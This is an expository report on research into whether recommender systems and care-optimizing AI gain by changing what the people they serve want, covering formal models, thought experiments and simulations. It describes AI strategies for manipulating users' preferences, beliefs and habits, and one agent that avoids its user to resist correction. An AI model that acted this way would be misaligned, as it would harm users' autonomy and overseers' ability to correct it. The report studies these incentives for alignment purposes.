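# Recommender systems that change what users want, as evidence about AI built to satisfy people

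## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

Recommender systems are programs that choose which posts, videos, songs or products a person sees on a website or app. They are the largest deployed example of machines optimized on human responses. Some AI researchers cite them as early proof of a more general danger, which is that a system scored on whether people get what they want might raise its score by changing what they want.

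Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine a woman, Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that and order fast food. If its developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, it could earn a high score in two ways. It could help her keep to her plan, or it could soothe her worries about her health until she eats fast food without guilt. If soothing raises her satisfaction more than encouragement does, soothing is the better strategy. Alice would end up sincerely satisfied. Her earlier self might be horrified, but the score counts only her later satisfaction.

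The assistant is a small example of a care-optimizing AI, which here means an AI whose objective is to satisfy another agent's preferences, achieve that agent's goals or promote its wellbeing. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes building machines that learn and carry out human preferences, and he devotes part of the book to how changeable preferences complicate this plan.

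In this report, a preference is what a person wants or would choose among given options, as distinct from their beliefs, habits and recorded clicks. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants, compared with what they would have come to want without the system. Beneficiary tampering is this report's term for Alice's second outcome, in which an AI changes the wants of the person it serves to make those wants easier to satisfy.

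### What a recommender optimizes

On a large platform, the software first narrows the available items to a few hundred candidates. It then uses records of behaviour to predict how likely the user is to respond to each one, and shows the items in roughly that order, with adjustments for things such as variety. In the essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Arvind Narayanan summarises the method as looking at how similar users engaged with similar posts.

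Engagement means recorded behaviour that a platform counts as success. Facebook has used a weighted average of likes, reactions, reshares and comments. YouTube optimized for clicks until 2012, which led to many misleading thumbnails, and then switched to expected watch time. Such measures are attractive because they are available immediately for every item, whereas nobody has a good way to trace one recommendation's effect on whether a user is content a year later. Predictions of engagement are less accurate than the reputation of these systems suggests. According to Narayanan, users engage with fewer than 1% of recommended posts on most platforms, and a little over 5% on TikTok.

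A click is weak evidence of what a user wants. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) describes two students who click on the same three articles about campus politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends are in the cover photos. Their click records are identical, but if both were offered an article on federal politics, only the first would be likely to read it.

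The optimization horizon, meaning how far into the future the score counts results, also matters. Engineers train a myopic system only on the immediate response to each choice, so it gains nothing by giving up a click today to make the user more likely to click next month. Reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by trial and error to raise its total reward over a sequence of actions, can make that trade worthwhile. Recommenders were traditionally myopic, but *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a growing trend towards optimizing for long-term engagement, usually with RL.

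### Russell's claim and the request for evidence

Russell writes that social media algorithms typically maximize click-through, the probability that a user clicks on what the platform presents. According to him, the way to do this is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," rather than simply to show people what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in their clicks, so the algorithm learns to modify the user's mind to maximize its own reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO, among the consequences.

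Making users more predictable can help a recommender system get more clicks because it can then choose articles they will click on. Suppose one user clicks on half of all political articles, whichever side the articles favour, while another clicks on every right-wing article and no left-wing one. Shown an even mix, the two click equally often. Once the system has learned the second user's preference, it can get a click every time by showing only right-wing articles, but no selection gets more than one click for every two articles shown to the first user. Predictability is not sufficient, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable but useless to the platform. Later in the book, Russell describes the motive differently, writing that a machine might modify human preferences to make them "easier to satisfy". This is the version that bears on care-optimizing AI, and Russell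 refers back to click-through as a case already seen.

Russell presents all this as already happening. Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff (2021), responded in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He agreed that a sufficiently sophisticated system can and must behave this way, but doubted that current systems do. He reasoned that making people more predictable is hard, so any gain from it would be lost in the noise, and would in any case be small compared with the gain from showing people what they are already likely to click on. He also distinguished changing what people want from giving them information. An algorithm that introduces someone to a new YouTube channel may have made a series of later clicks more likely without altering what that person wants.

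The replies contained anecdotes about cable news and much argument about incentives. One commenter pointed out that Facebook had tried deep RL for choosing notifications, which would give the system at least a theoretical incentive to change its users, though it was unclear whether a myopic method could have done the same job. Another, reallyeli, asked why anyone should prefer Russell's explanation to the simpler one that people click on extreme political content, so a click-maximizing algorithm shows them more of it. Freitas-Groff also favoured the simpler explanation and could not see why Russell thought it was wrong.

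Russell kept making the claim; a review in the New Statesman (2021) quotes a version of it from his BBC Reith Lectures. He was more guarded in a research paper he co-wrote soon afterwards with Carroll, Dragan and others. They wrote that any recommender will influence preferences somewhat, but that the degree of undesirable and manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured".

Researchers have several names for the phenomenon, but none means quite the same as beneficiary tampering. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, which includes driving users away as well as changing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans use "user tampering" for a recommender's influence on a user's preferences or opinions as a means to later engagement. They define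 it formally, but they treat preferences, opinions, beliefs and interests as interchangeable, which doesn't work for the present question. *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from Russell's passage and uses the term "preference manipulation". *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses "preference laundering" to describe a system that appears to serve a user's wishes while shaping them towards its own ends. Beneficiary tampering is stricter because it requires that the wants become easier to satisfy. It is also broader than user tampering, since it applies to any AI that serves a person, whatever the score measures.

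### Five links

Ashton and Franklin point out that after users have used an adaptive system for a while, an observer cannot know whether it is doing a really good job or has altered their preferences so that it seems to be. High engagement is consistent with both. A full demonstration that a deployed system tampers with the people it is meant to benefit would have to establish five things.

1. The objective rewards changing preferences.
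2. A trained system finds this strategy.
3. Real users' preferences change because of the system.
4. They change towards what is easier to satisfy.
5. The change occurs because it pays, and is not a by-product.

Krueger and colleagues offer terms that help describe the gap between the first two. An incentive is present if the behaviour would raise the score. It is revealed if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and pursued if the learner performs it. A mathematical model can establish that an incentive is present, but a particular system may not pursue it, because the strategy may be too hard to learn or other ways of raising the score may dominate. Freitas-Groff's doubt is roughly this last possibility. A click gives the system feedback within seconds, while the effect of a slight change of taste that brings a few extra clicks next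 month has to be distinguished from the effects of everything else that happened to the person in between.

Evidence for the third link needs a comparison, since people's wants change anyway. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose as one baseline the way preferences would develop under a recommender that picks items at random, a rough stand-in for having no recommender. Freitas-Groff sketched a similar experiment, which would expose one group to a recommender and keep another away from it, then put both in the same environment to see whether the first group has become more predictable. He conceded that this design would not separate new wants from new information. Randomized experiments on live platforms, including the one on X, rely on the same kind of comparison.

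It is easy to overlook that the change must make users easier to satisfy. Some wants are easier to satisfy because the platform has more content for them, or because a strong taste produces more engagement than a lukewarm one. A study that finds users angrier at the opposing party has found an effect, quite possibly a harmful one, but it does not establish the fourth link unless it also shows that the angrier users are easier to satisfy. Russell connects the two with the premise that extreme users are more predictable. He allows that there may be articles die-hard centrists reliably click on, and says only that it is hard to imagine what they would be.

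The fifth link is the hardest to test. In the forum discussion, reallyeli framed it as a counterfactual, asking whether training would select a model that shows less extreme content if that content did not make people's views more predictable. He or she guessed that training would select the same model, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. If that guess is right, any radicalization is a by-product. Such by-products are quite possible, since Carroll, Dragan and colleagues note that even myopic recommenders can influence users in systematically undesirable ways.

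Whether a model radicalizes people "intentionally" matters a good deal for forecasts, although another commenter objected that it is beside the point, which seems right for the people it radicalizes. If changing users helps a system meet its objective, one would expect a more capable optimizer to find better ways of changing them. If the change is an accident of showing people clickable things, greater capability could make it larger or smaller. The same thread contains an idea for a test: let the algorithm choose between an item with a high chance of a click and an item with a lower chance that leaves those who do click more polarized. Only later clicks could make the second item the better choice, so if a system regularly chose it, and stopped when later clicks no longer counted, its behavior would be hard to explain as merely following existing tastes.

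### Four rival explanations

Suppose users click on different things after some months with a recommender, and the platform's figures have improved. At least four ordinary processes could produce this without any tampering.

When a user's feed changes, the recommender may only have learned tastes the user already had. A new user's feed is based on guesses, and it can change a lot as those guesses improve, even if the user's tastes stay the same. This kind of learning can make even a controlled study misleading. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a temporary moderation campaign, meant to promote social good, increased engagement on a platform even after the campaign ended. The evidence, including a shift in the categories of content in users' feeds, suggests that this happened because the recommender had learned from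 users' behavior during the campaign, rather than because of persuasion or novelty.

Users may instead have discovered options they had not known about, like the viewer with the new YouTube channel. Russell himself separates preference change from what he calls preference update, in which people learn more about preferences they already have. Someone who has never tasted durian does not know whether they will like it, and a first bite tells them without changing their taste. Ozzie Gooen, replying to Freitas-Groff, thought the line between preferences and information was thin, and asked which side a disagreement over abortion would fall on. Gooen has a point. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues offer one idealized way to draw the line, which is to ask how an omniscient user's preferences would have evolved, but no experiment can observe such a user.

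Habit is a third candidate, since people may open an app more often without wanting to. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a philosophical paper on algorithmic filtering, cites an experiment in which 78 percent of participants set binding limits and were still using those limits in the final weeks, even when nobody offered them an incentive. People who restrain themselves like this have not obviously come to want more of what they are restricting, but the usage log shows only the hours. Removing the influence and watching what persists does not fully resolve this either. Russell points out that if new behaviour outlasts a nudge (a small change to how a choice is presented), the lasting change may lie in the person's preferences or in whatever turns preferences into behaviour.

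Finally, dissatisfied users may have left. In an example from Krueger and colleagues, an outlet that publishes inflammatory material can appeal to people with extreme views and alienate moderates, and this change of audience may look like an improvement in the recommender's performance. Suppose a hypothetical platform has 500 moderate users who click twice a day and 500 partisans who click six times, for an average of four. If 400 of the moderates quit, the average rises by a third, to 5.3, although no individual has changed. Total clicks fall from 4,000 to 3,200, so whether this counts as success depends on which figure the platform optimizes. Following the same people over time would show that the audience had changed rather than the individuals, provided that the study also follows those who quit. Platforms often cannot do this well. A user may take six months to decide that an app is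 of no lasting benefit, and most randomized tests of a design change, as Narayanan points out, end long before that.

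## Formal models: when satisfying preferences rewards changing them

Whether an objective rewards changing people depends only on the objective and its environment, so researchers can work it out on paper before training a system or recruiting subjects. Kasirzadeh and Evans diagram the causes and effects in a recommender and look for a path to reward that passes through the user. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Alice and her diet assistant, define a decision problem in which a person's standards can change, and calculate which behaviour scores highest.

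### A path to reward through the user

A causal influence diagram shows what can affect what in a decision problem. Squares stand for decisions, circles for facts about the world that may vary, and diamonds for rewards. A solid arrow means one thing can affect another. A dashed arrow into a square marks information the system has when it makes that decision.

These diagrams help to find instrumental goals. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) say in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a system has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Calling this a "goal" implies nothing about whether the system has an inner life. Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from a decision to a reward in the diagram.

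Kasirzadeh and Evans start with a simple diagram of a recommender. At each step the system has a record of recent clicks (the state), chooses an item, and receives a reward that depends on how the record changes. This diagram leaves out the user, so it cannot explain why the two students with identical click records would respond differently to an article on federal politics. They therefore add a hidden variable, θ, for the interests that the click record fails to capture. They draw one new arrow from each recommendation to the user's later interests, because what people read can change their interests, and another from those interests to the next click record.

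The diagram now contains two routes from a recommendation to a reward:

- Recommendation → click record → reward. The user sees an item and clicks on it. This is the route the designers intend.
- Recommendation → changed interests → later click record → later reward. The user sees an item, comes to want something different, and then clicks on a later item.

The second route pays off at least one step later, so it is of no use to a myopic system.

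Everitt and colleagues point out that an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another, so a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish one. A recommender whose users never changed their interests could have the same diagram. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore treat the path through users' interests as a prerequisite, and also require that the system be able to raise its expected reward by using it.

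Their two definitions distinguish the opportunity to tamper with users from actually doing it. User tampering is *learnable* if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's hidden interests at some step. A recommender *exploits* user tampering if and only if, in at least one state, its recommendation differs from the one it would have made after the same training in a world where recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. Learnability is necessary but not sufficient for exploitation.

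The definition of exploitation resembles the counterfactual that reallyeli proposed in the forum discussion, and it is the closest this literature comes to formalizing the fifth link. Retraining a recommender in a world where people are unaffected by what they read is possible only in a simulation, where a programmer can switch that effect off.

Read literally, though, the definition is too broad. Suppose a recommender withholds misleading headlines because they would make readers like the site less. If headlines had no lasting effect on readers, the same training would have produced a recommender that used them. The two policies differ, so the recommender that withholds them counts as exploiting user tampering. The definition identifies whether an effect on users shapes the system's choices, but not how the users change or whether they would mind.

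### Tampering with the reward or with the world

Everitt and colleagues focus mainly on systems that corrupt the process that computes their reward. In their running example, an agent on a grid is supposed to collect diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake. The agent can also step on tiles that change which objects are rewarded, and an ordinary RL agent scores highest by turning on rewards for both rocks and diamonds and then collecting everything.

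A recommender's user seems to act as part of its reward process, since the user's response determines the reward for a recommendation. Everitt and colleagues lean towards this view. They mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to generate more likes. If that is true and the intended task is to serve useful content, they write, these algorithms already tamper with their reward process.

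Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree, because a recommender's reward function is a fixed formula that turns clicks or likes into numbers, and changes in the user's mind don't alter it. The user is part of the environment. When the user's interests change, the user clicks on an article they would previously have ignored. This is a change in the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, so Kasirzadeh and Evans call it "transition tampering".

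The label matters in practice because several remedies for a corrupted reward function work only if the hidden quantity has no effect on what happens next in the environment. A user's interests do affect the next click. Removing all trace of past clicks from the state would break this connection, but then the recommender could not learn which recommendations succeed.

The distinction is less clear for a care-optimizing AI. Its objective refers to the person's preferences, so changing them alters both the person's behavior and the standard for judging the AI's work. A system scored on clicks gains from changing someone only if that person then clicks more, but an AI scored on satisfaction can gain even if nothing else improves, because the person now rates the same events more highly.

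### A person whose standards can change

Engineers usually describe an RL problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states after each action, and one reward function. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP, which has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the outside world
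- Θ, the possible states of the person's mind
- A, the actions open to the AI
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the mind to θ′ when the AI takes action a in world state s and state of mind θ
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind

In each state of mind, a person can score any event, including events that happen while they are in a different state of mind. People do make such judgments, as when someone is appalled now by the idea of a future in which they are happily deceived.

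The symbol θ covers preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how the person evaluates what the AI does, because current methods for learning from human feedback don't separate these things. An incentive to change θ may therefore be an incentive to change what someone believes rather than what they want, and the theory alone doesn't determine which.

Carroll and colleagues measure influence against how the person's mind would have developed if the AI had always done nothing. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximizes it makes the person's mind develop differently from that baseline. The change can be a side effect, whereas Everitt and colleagues' definition requires the change itself to bring in reward. So the DR-MDP results bear on the first link, but applying them to the fifth would require further argument.

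In Carroll and colleagues' main example, the only thing that can change is a man called Bob. At each step, an AI either exposes him to conspiracy theories or does nothing. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob rates each exposure −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. In his natural state he values inaction at 10 a step, judging by a second example that they describe as mathematically identical.

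Suppose the score for each step comes from Bob as he is at that step, an objective they call real-time reward. Over a horizon of H steps, constant exposure earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100H − 200,

while constant inaction earns 10H. With two steps, inaction wins by 20 to 0. With three, exposure wins by 100 to 30, and with ten by 800 to 100. The result does not depend on the uncertain 10, since exposure would also start to win at three steps if inaction were worth nothing. Carroll and colleagues argue that RL recommenders implicitly maximize this kind of score, because each click comes from the user as he or she is at the time.

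One could argue that if the numbers are right, converting Bob is right too, since he gains more than he loses, but this assumes that the marks from different versions of Bob share a common scale. One could also object that natural Bob, if he really hated the prospect, should have given exposure a mark low enough to outweigh all the later gains. But if natural Bob can adjust his marks to get the result he wants, so can converted Bob, and each could keep adjusting in response to the other without end.

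The problem with the common scale is clearer when a person has two possible states of mind and in both would rather the AI did nothing. The original self gives inaction 5 and influence 0. The changed self scores both options higher, giving inaction 25 and influence 20. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns a total real-time reward of 50, while influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 185. An AI choosing between these two courses to maximise real-time reward would therefore influence the person, even though both selves prefer inaction.

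Bob comes to want what the AI gives him. A cooperative cooking game called Overcooked supplies a case in which a helper would steer someone towards a want that is easier to satisfy. A human and a robot prepare soup, and each soup requires three deliveries of onions to a pot and one delivery of a plate. The human also enjoys some tasks more than others. Let θ be the weight on onions, between 0 and 1, with 1 − θ on plates. The reward at each step is then

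change in game score + θ × (onion delivered) + (1 − θ) × (plate delivered).

Doing a task makes the human like it more. Each onion moves θ halfway to 1, and each plate moves it halfway to 0. A human who cares only about plates (θ = 0) gets one point of enjoyment per soup, while one who cares only about onions (θ = 1) gets three. If the robot's objective is the human's real-time reward, it can gain by blocking the plates until the human gives up and starts carrying onions, even though the soup is no better. Carroll and colleagues offer this as a thought experiment and did not train a robot to see whether it would learn to block the plates.

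They also prove a general result, Theorem 1, for a restricted class of DR-MDPs. The class contains finite problems with no randomness and just two states of mind, the original and the changed. The change happens only if the AI takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and it is permanent. Write r̄ for the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited run. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

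r̄(π, s′, θ_changed) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ_original) > ε,

where ε is a positive number, s₀ is the starting state, s′ is the state immediately after the change, and the maximum covers every policy π₀ that never causes the change. Then, for a sufficiently long horizon, every policy that maximizes real-time reward changes the person.

The proof works because reaching the point of change takes a fixed number of steps, so the reward lost along the way is also fixed. After that, the advantage grows by at least ε per step on average, so it eventually exceeds any fixed loss. The theorem doesn't cover Bob, because he reverts when the AI stops, but similar arithmetic applies to him.

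If an AI can move someone into a state of mind that makes them easier to please in the long run, doing so is worthwhile for the AI when it plans far enough ahead. The theorem assumes, but does not prove, that real people have such states of mind and that a recommender can bring them about.

### Longer and shorter horizons

Krueger and colleagues, among others, recommend keeping systems myopic by shortening their horizon, but other researchers have found influence incentives even at a horizon of one step. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these findings by separating three effects.

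A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If a change takes at least 20 steps, a system trained on runs of 10 steps can never complete it during training.

Lengthening the horizon can also make influence worthwhile. While a system is changing someone's preferences, it gives up chances to satisfy their current ones, and a short horizon may end before later rewards make up for the loss, as in Bob's case at two steps.

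The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a system with a longer horizon can take later harm into account. A misleading headline gets more engagement today but makes the reader disillusioned with the site. Suppose it is worth 3 points now, against 2 for an honest headline, and every later visit by a disillusioned reader is worth only 1. A system that counts only one step chooses the misleading headline. Over ten steps, that choice earns 12 points, while honest headlines throughout would earn 20. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

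These effects can follow one another in the same problem as the horizon lengthens. In one constructed example, leaving the person alone earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence is the better strategy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. In a more contrived example, influence is optimal at odd horizons but not at even ones. Lengthening the horizon to get rid of clickbait might also give the system time to use a slower strategy, such as encouraging addiction.

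A system's horizon can be hard to determine. Suppose a platform predicts how long a user's whole session will last after each possible recommendation, then picks the video with the longest predicted session. This looks myopic because the system picks one video at a time without planning a sequence. But the platform then retrains its predictor on the resulting sessions and chooses again. Carroll and colleagues show that each round corresponds to a step in a standard RL procedure, so with accurate enough predictions the platform would eventually reach the same policy as RL. They suggest treating the longest period covered by the metrics as the system's true horizon. In practice, poor predictions, shifting audiences and later adjustments for variety may weaken the effect, and they note that nobody has yet studied by how much.

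A recommender that predicts whether the user will still be using it next month has a month-long objective, even if it makes no plans. The reassurance that most recommenders are myopic therefore applies less clearly to it than to a system that predicts only the next click.

### Whose preferences should count

If the trouble comes from scoring each step by the current self, one could score it another way. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and the table gives the best-scoring behaviour for three people under each of the six most relevant here. Bob begins in his natural state unless the table says otherwise. Derek, whom they adapt from an example by the philosopher Derek Parfit, has a great ambition to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. He will pursue it only if the AI motivates him. The third is a reader to whom the AI can show honest news or clickbait, over a horizon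 of fewer than three steps. Where behaviours tie, Carroll and colleagues list the one that seems least desirable.

| Whose marks count | Bob | Derek | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current self, over all steps | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Honest news, with clickbait at the last step |
| The final self | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry, then stops at the last step | Honest news |
| The initial self | Leaves him alone, but keeps him a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
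| The self that would have developed without the AI | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| The current self, for the immediate step only | Leaves him alone unless he is already a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait, until it disillusions the reader |
| All selves, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Honest news |

Judging by the final self has some appeal, since people often understand their lives better in retrospect. But it also gives an AI the most freedom to manipulate, because it ignores the objections of the person's earlier selves. Under this objective, converting Bob is optimal even with a horizon of one step. Alice's assistant, whose score depended on her later satisfaction, had much the same freedom. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chat assistants on people's ratings is similar to this objective.

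If the assistant is judged only by Alice's original preferences, it gets no credit for persuading her to want fast food. Everitt and colleagues analyse a version of this idea for machines, in which an agent evaluates its future by its present reward function. Whether the agent resists correction depends on how it plans. An agent that takes into account that a different reward function would lead it to act differently later can gain by protecting the present one. In the grid example, it avoids the user, who would correct it, and keeps collecting rocks. An agent that plans as though its present function will always govern its actions has no reason to avoid correction and ends up collecting diamonds as intended.

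With people, freezing the initial preferences fails in several ways, the first of which is lock-in. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, the AI's best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he recovers. Relearning his preferences every few months may not help, because by then he will sincerely ask for more of the same. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a therapy chatbot that learns its objective from a man who endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them. In the cooking game, a robot that serves a human's original preference for plates would stop the human from picking up an onion, in case they came to like onions.

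Judging the AI only by people's initial preferences doesn't even remove its incentive to change them. Derek's initial self wants him to be a poet, so the AI pushes him into a life that turns him against poetry, and then keeps him in that life. His later self rates each step −10, but those ratings don't count toward the AI's score. Changing the example's numbers could make his later self arbitrarily miserable without affecting that score.

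Kasirzadeh and Evans raise a more practical difficulty. They consider a recommender that models a user's tastes and earns reward for the engagement this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. This might remove the incentive to change the user's tastes. But if the user independently became interested in politics, the system would still recommend little political content. Updating the model would require a way to tell changes the user would have made anyway from changes the recommender caused.

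One could instead score the AI by the preferences the person would have developed without it. This allows for natural growth, but if an AI helped Alice become wiser than she would have been on her own, her new standards would not count toward its score. This approach also doesn't rule out harmful influence, as Derek's case shows, since he would have kept his ambition without the AI. Carroll and colleagues also consider maximizing real-time reward while forbidding the AI to shift a person's preferences from their natural course. This rule leaves all three people in the table unharmed, but it would forbid much of what a tutor or therapist is for.

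A myopic objective gives Alice's assistant no incentive to invest in changing her, but also no incentive to consider the later effects of its actions. It would order the fast food if that pleased her most at that moment, and would soothe her worries if that worked immediately.

Carroll and colleagues propose a more cautious rule, which they call unambiguous desirability. A policy π passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ,

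where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by the person in state of mind θ. Every version of the person that the AI could bring about must consider the outcome at least as good as having no AI. Among the policies that pass, the AI chooses one that no other policy in the group improves on for some selves without being worse for others. This permits some influence. Taylor, for instance, cannot choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that remaining stuck would be the worst outcome. The AI may push Taylor either way.

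Giving everyone a veto often leaves the AI with nothing it may do. Natural Bob and converted Bob cannot agree on any exposure, so the AI must stay idle. The rule also gives a veto to selves who exist only because the AI has the power to create them. A more capable AI could create more of these selves, so the rule might become more restrictive as the AI became more useful. Inaction is also hard to define for a recommender, which has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat honest news as the default and admit that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

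Diana's case has the same mathematics as Bob's, and it suggests that no formula will settle these questions. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, but she doesn't want it to. Once she is energized, she is glad of the nudges and wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired. Replacing "nudge" with "expose to conspiracy theories" gives Bob's case, with the same states, actions and rewards. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. An objective that uses only the states, actions and rewards must treat the two cases alike, so a designer who wants different answers has to judge which influences are legitimate.

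### The power to steer

The theorem's premise that an AI can move people to a more rewarding state of mind depends partly on how much influence it has. Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of this in 2022, which they call performative power. Take a population U of users and a set F of actions open to a platform. Let z(u) be the data that user u would generate under present conditions, and z_f(u) the data the same user would generate if the platform took action f. Performative power is the greatest average difference that any available action can make:

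P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over all users and "dist" is whatever measure of distance suits the data. A platform that cannot alter what its users do has a performative power of zero.

The measure covers only a platform's ability to steer users, not whether it has a reason to do so. Because the distance has no direction, it does not distinguish users who become easier to satisfy from users who become harder to satisfy. It also depends on what the data record. Moving a video from the top of a page to the bottom may greatly reduce the number of people who click on it without changing what anyone wants. Supporting the premise of Theorem 1 would require measuring preferences themselves, then showing that the platform could change them in ways that raise its score.

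The models therefore establish only the first of the five links, and only under stated conditions. They assume that the person's possible states of mind and the ways of moving between them are known, and they identify the best policy but don't show whether a learner would find it. Carroll and colleagues offer their examples as proof that failures are possible. They chose numbers that seemed plausible for a person in that state of mind to give, and Bob's numbers did not come from a real person.

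## Simulations, and one trained optimizer tested on people

The second link is whether a trained system learns to change what its users want. To test this, researchers write a small program that simulates a user, train a recommender on it, and see which strategy the recommender learns. The simulated user's preferences are numbers the researchers can read, so preference shifts are easy to measure. The researchers also write the rules for how those numbers change, so a simulation can test a learning algorithm but is no evidence that people's preferences follow the same rules.

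### An incentive that ordinary training misses

Krueger and colleagues wanted to know which training methods reveal an incentive to change the learner's own inputs. They built two "unit tests", problems so simple that any learner able to detect the incentive should act on it. The name comes from the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers and loses points for the square of each error. Both numbers average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected squared error in the current round. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces it by σ² in the next round, where σ² is the variance the other number would otherwise have had. If σ² is greater than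 0.25, a program scored over many rounds does best by deliberately making one prediction less accurate.

The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays each round against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round and lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that keeps cooperating averages 0, while one that keeps defecting averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent only on its reward for the current round, so it should defect. Despite its name, defection is the good outcome, because an agent that cooperates is giving up reward now to put itself in a better position later, much as a recommender might give up clicks to change what a user wants.

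Ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes learning algorithms by training many learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best-performing fifth, then randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's own training is the inner loop, and the selection among learners is the outer loop. With large populations and frequent selection, agents often cooperated and predictors often guessed above 0.5, although performance was measured the same way as before.

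One reason is that the outer loop works on a longer timescale. A learner gets no credit in its own training for a move that benefits it a round later. But the benefit arrives before the next selection, so learners that happened to make such moves are more likely to survive.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because population-based training also failed the test when it selected after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favors cooperation because a learner's current and previous choices are correlated. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it scores 0, while a habitual defector scores −1/2. A learner that switches to defection gains half a point once and then falls behind.

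They ran a control experiment for each explanation. In one, the outer loop adjusted the learners to raise their total reward over the interval, and it produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. The other had no outer loop and used Q-learning, a form of RL that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings. In 10 of 30 runs the agent cooperated most of the time, because its estimates mixed up the effect of its present move with that of its last one. The agent always learned to defect unless it began from an artificial starting point, which included a planted memory of a bad result from defecting.

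Companies test versions of a recommender against each other and keep the winner. They may therefore end up with one that sacrifices present clicks for later ones, even if engineers trained each version to maximize only immediate clicks.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. A learner that makes a sacrifice in one copy has moved to another before the benefit arrives, so a competitor receives it. In both tests, context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour almost to its level under ordinary training. The main exception was a population of 10 learners with selection after every round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

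### The same method on a simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues then tried population-based training on a toy news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small neural network predicts which article each visitor will click on and uses its predictions to choose the top article. In the simulation, seeing a type of article at the top always increases a user's interest in that type. Users who are interested in the top article also come back more often, while others come back less. The choice of top article therefore changes both what individual users want and which users visit the site.

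The network's only objective was accurate prediction. The experiment ran 20 trials with population-based training, an outer loop that compared 20 networks every ten steps and kept the most accurate, and 20 matched trials without it. The outer loop made the networks accurate sooner, but it also made the audience and its interests change faster, and interests ended up further from where they began. After a few hundred steps the site typically had only one type of user left. This is an extreme version of the departing moderates described earlier, and it can happen without anyone's tastes changing.

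Krueger and colleagues stress that the two rules guarantee some drift whatever the network does, so only the difference between the two sets of trials is informative. Compared with ordinary training at the same level of accuracy, population-based training caused more drift above about 60% accuracy and less below it, apparently because weak predictors had more to gain from learning to predict. The result also held only when the user types began in roughly equal numbers and the audience changed faster than individual interests did. Krueger and colleagues conjecture that if tastes change too quickly, the network has to keep relearning them, which gives the outer loop less opportunity to benefit.

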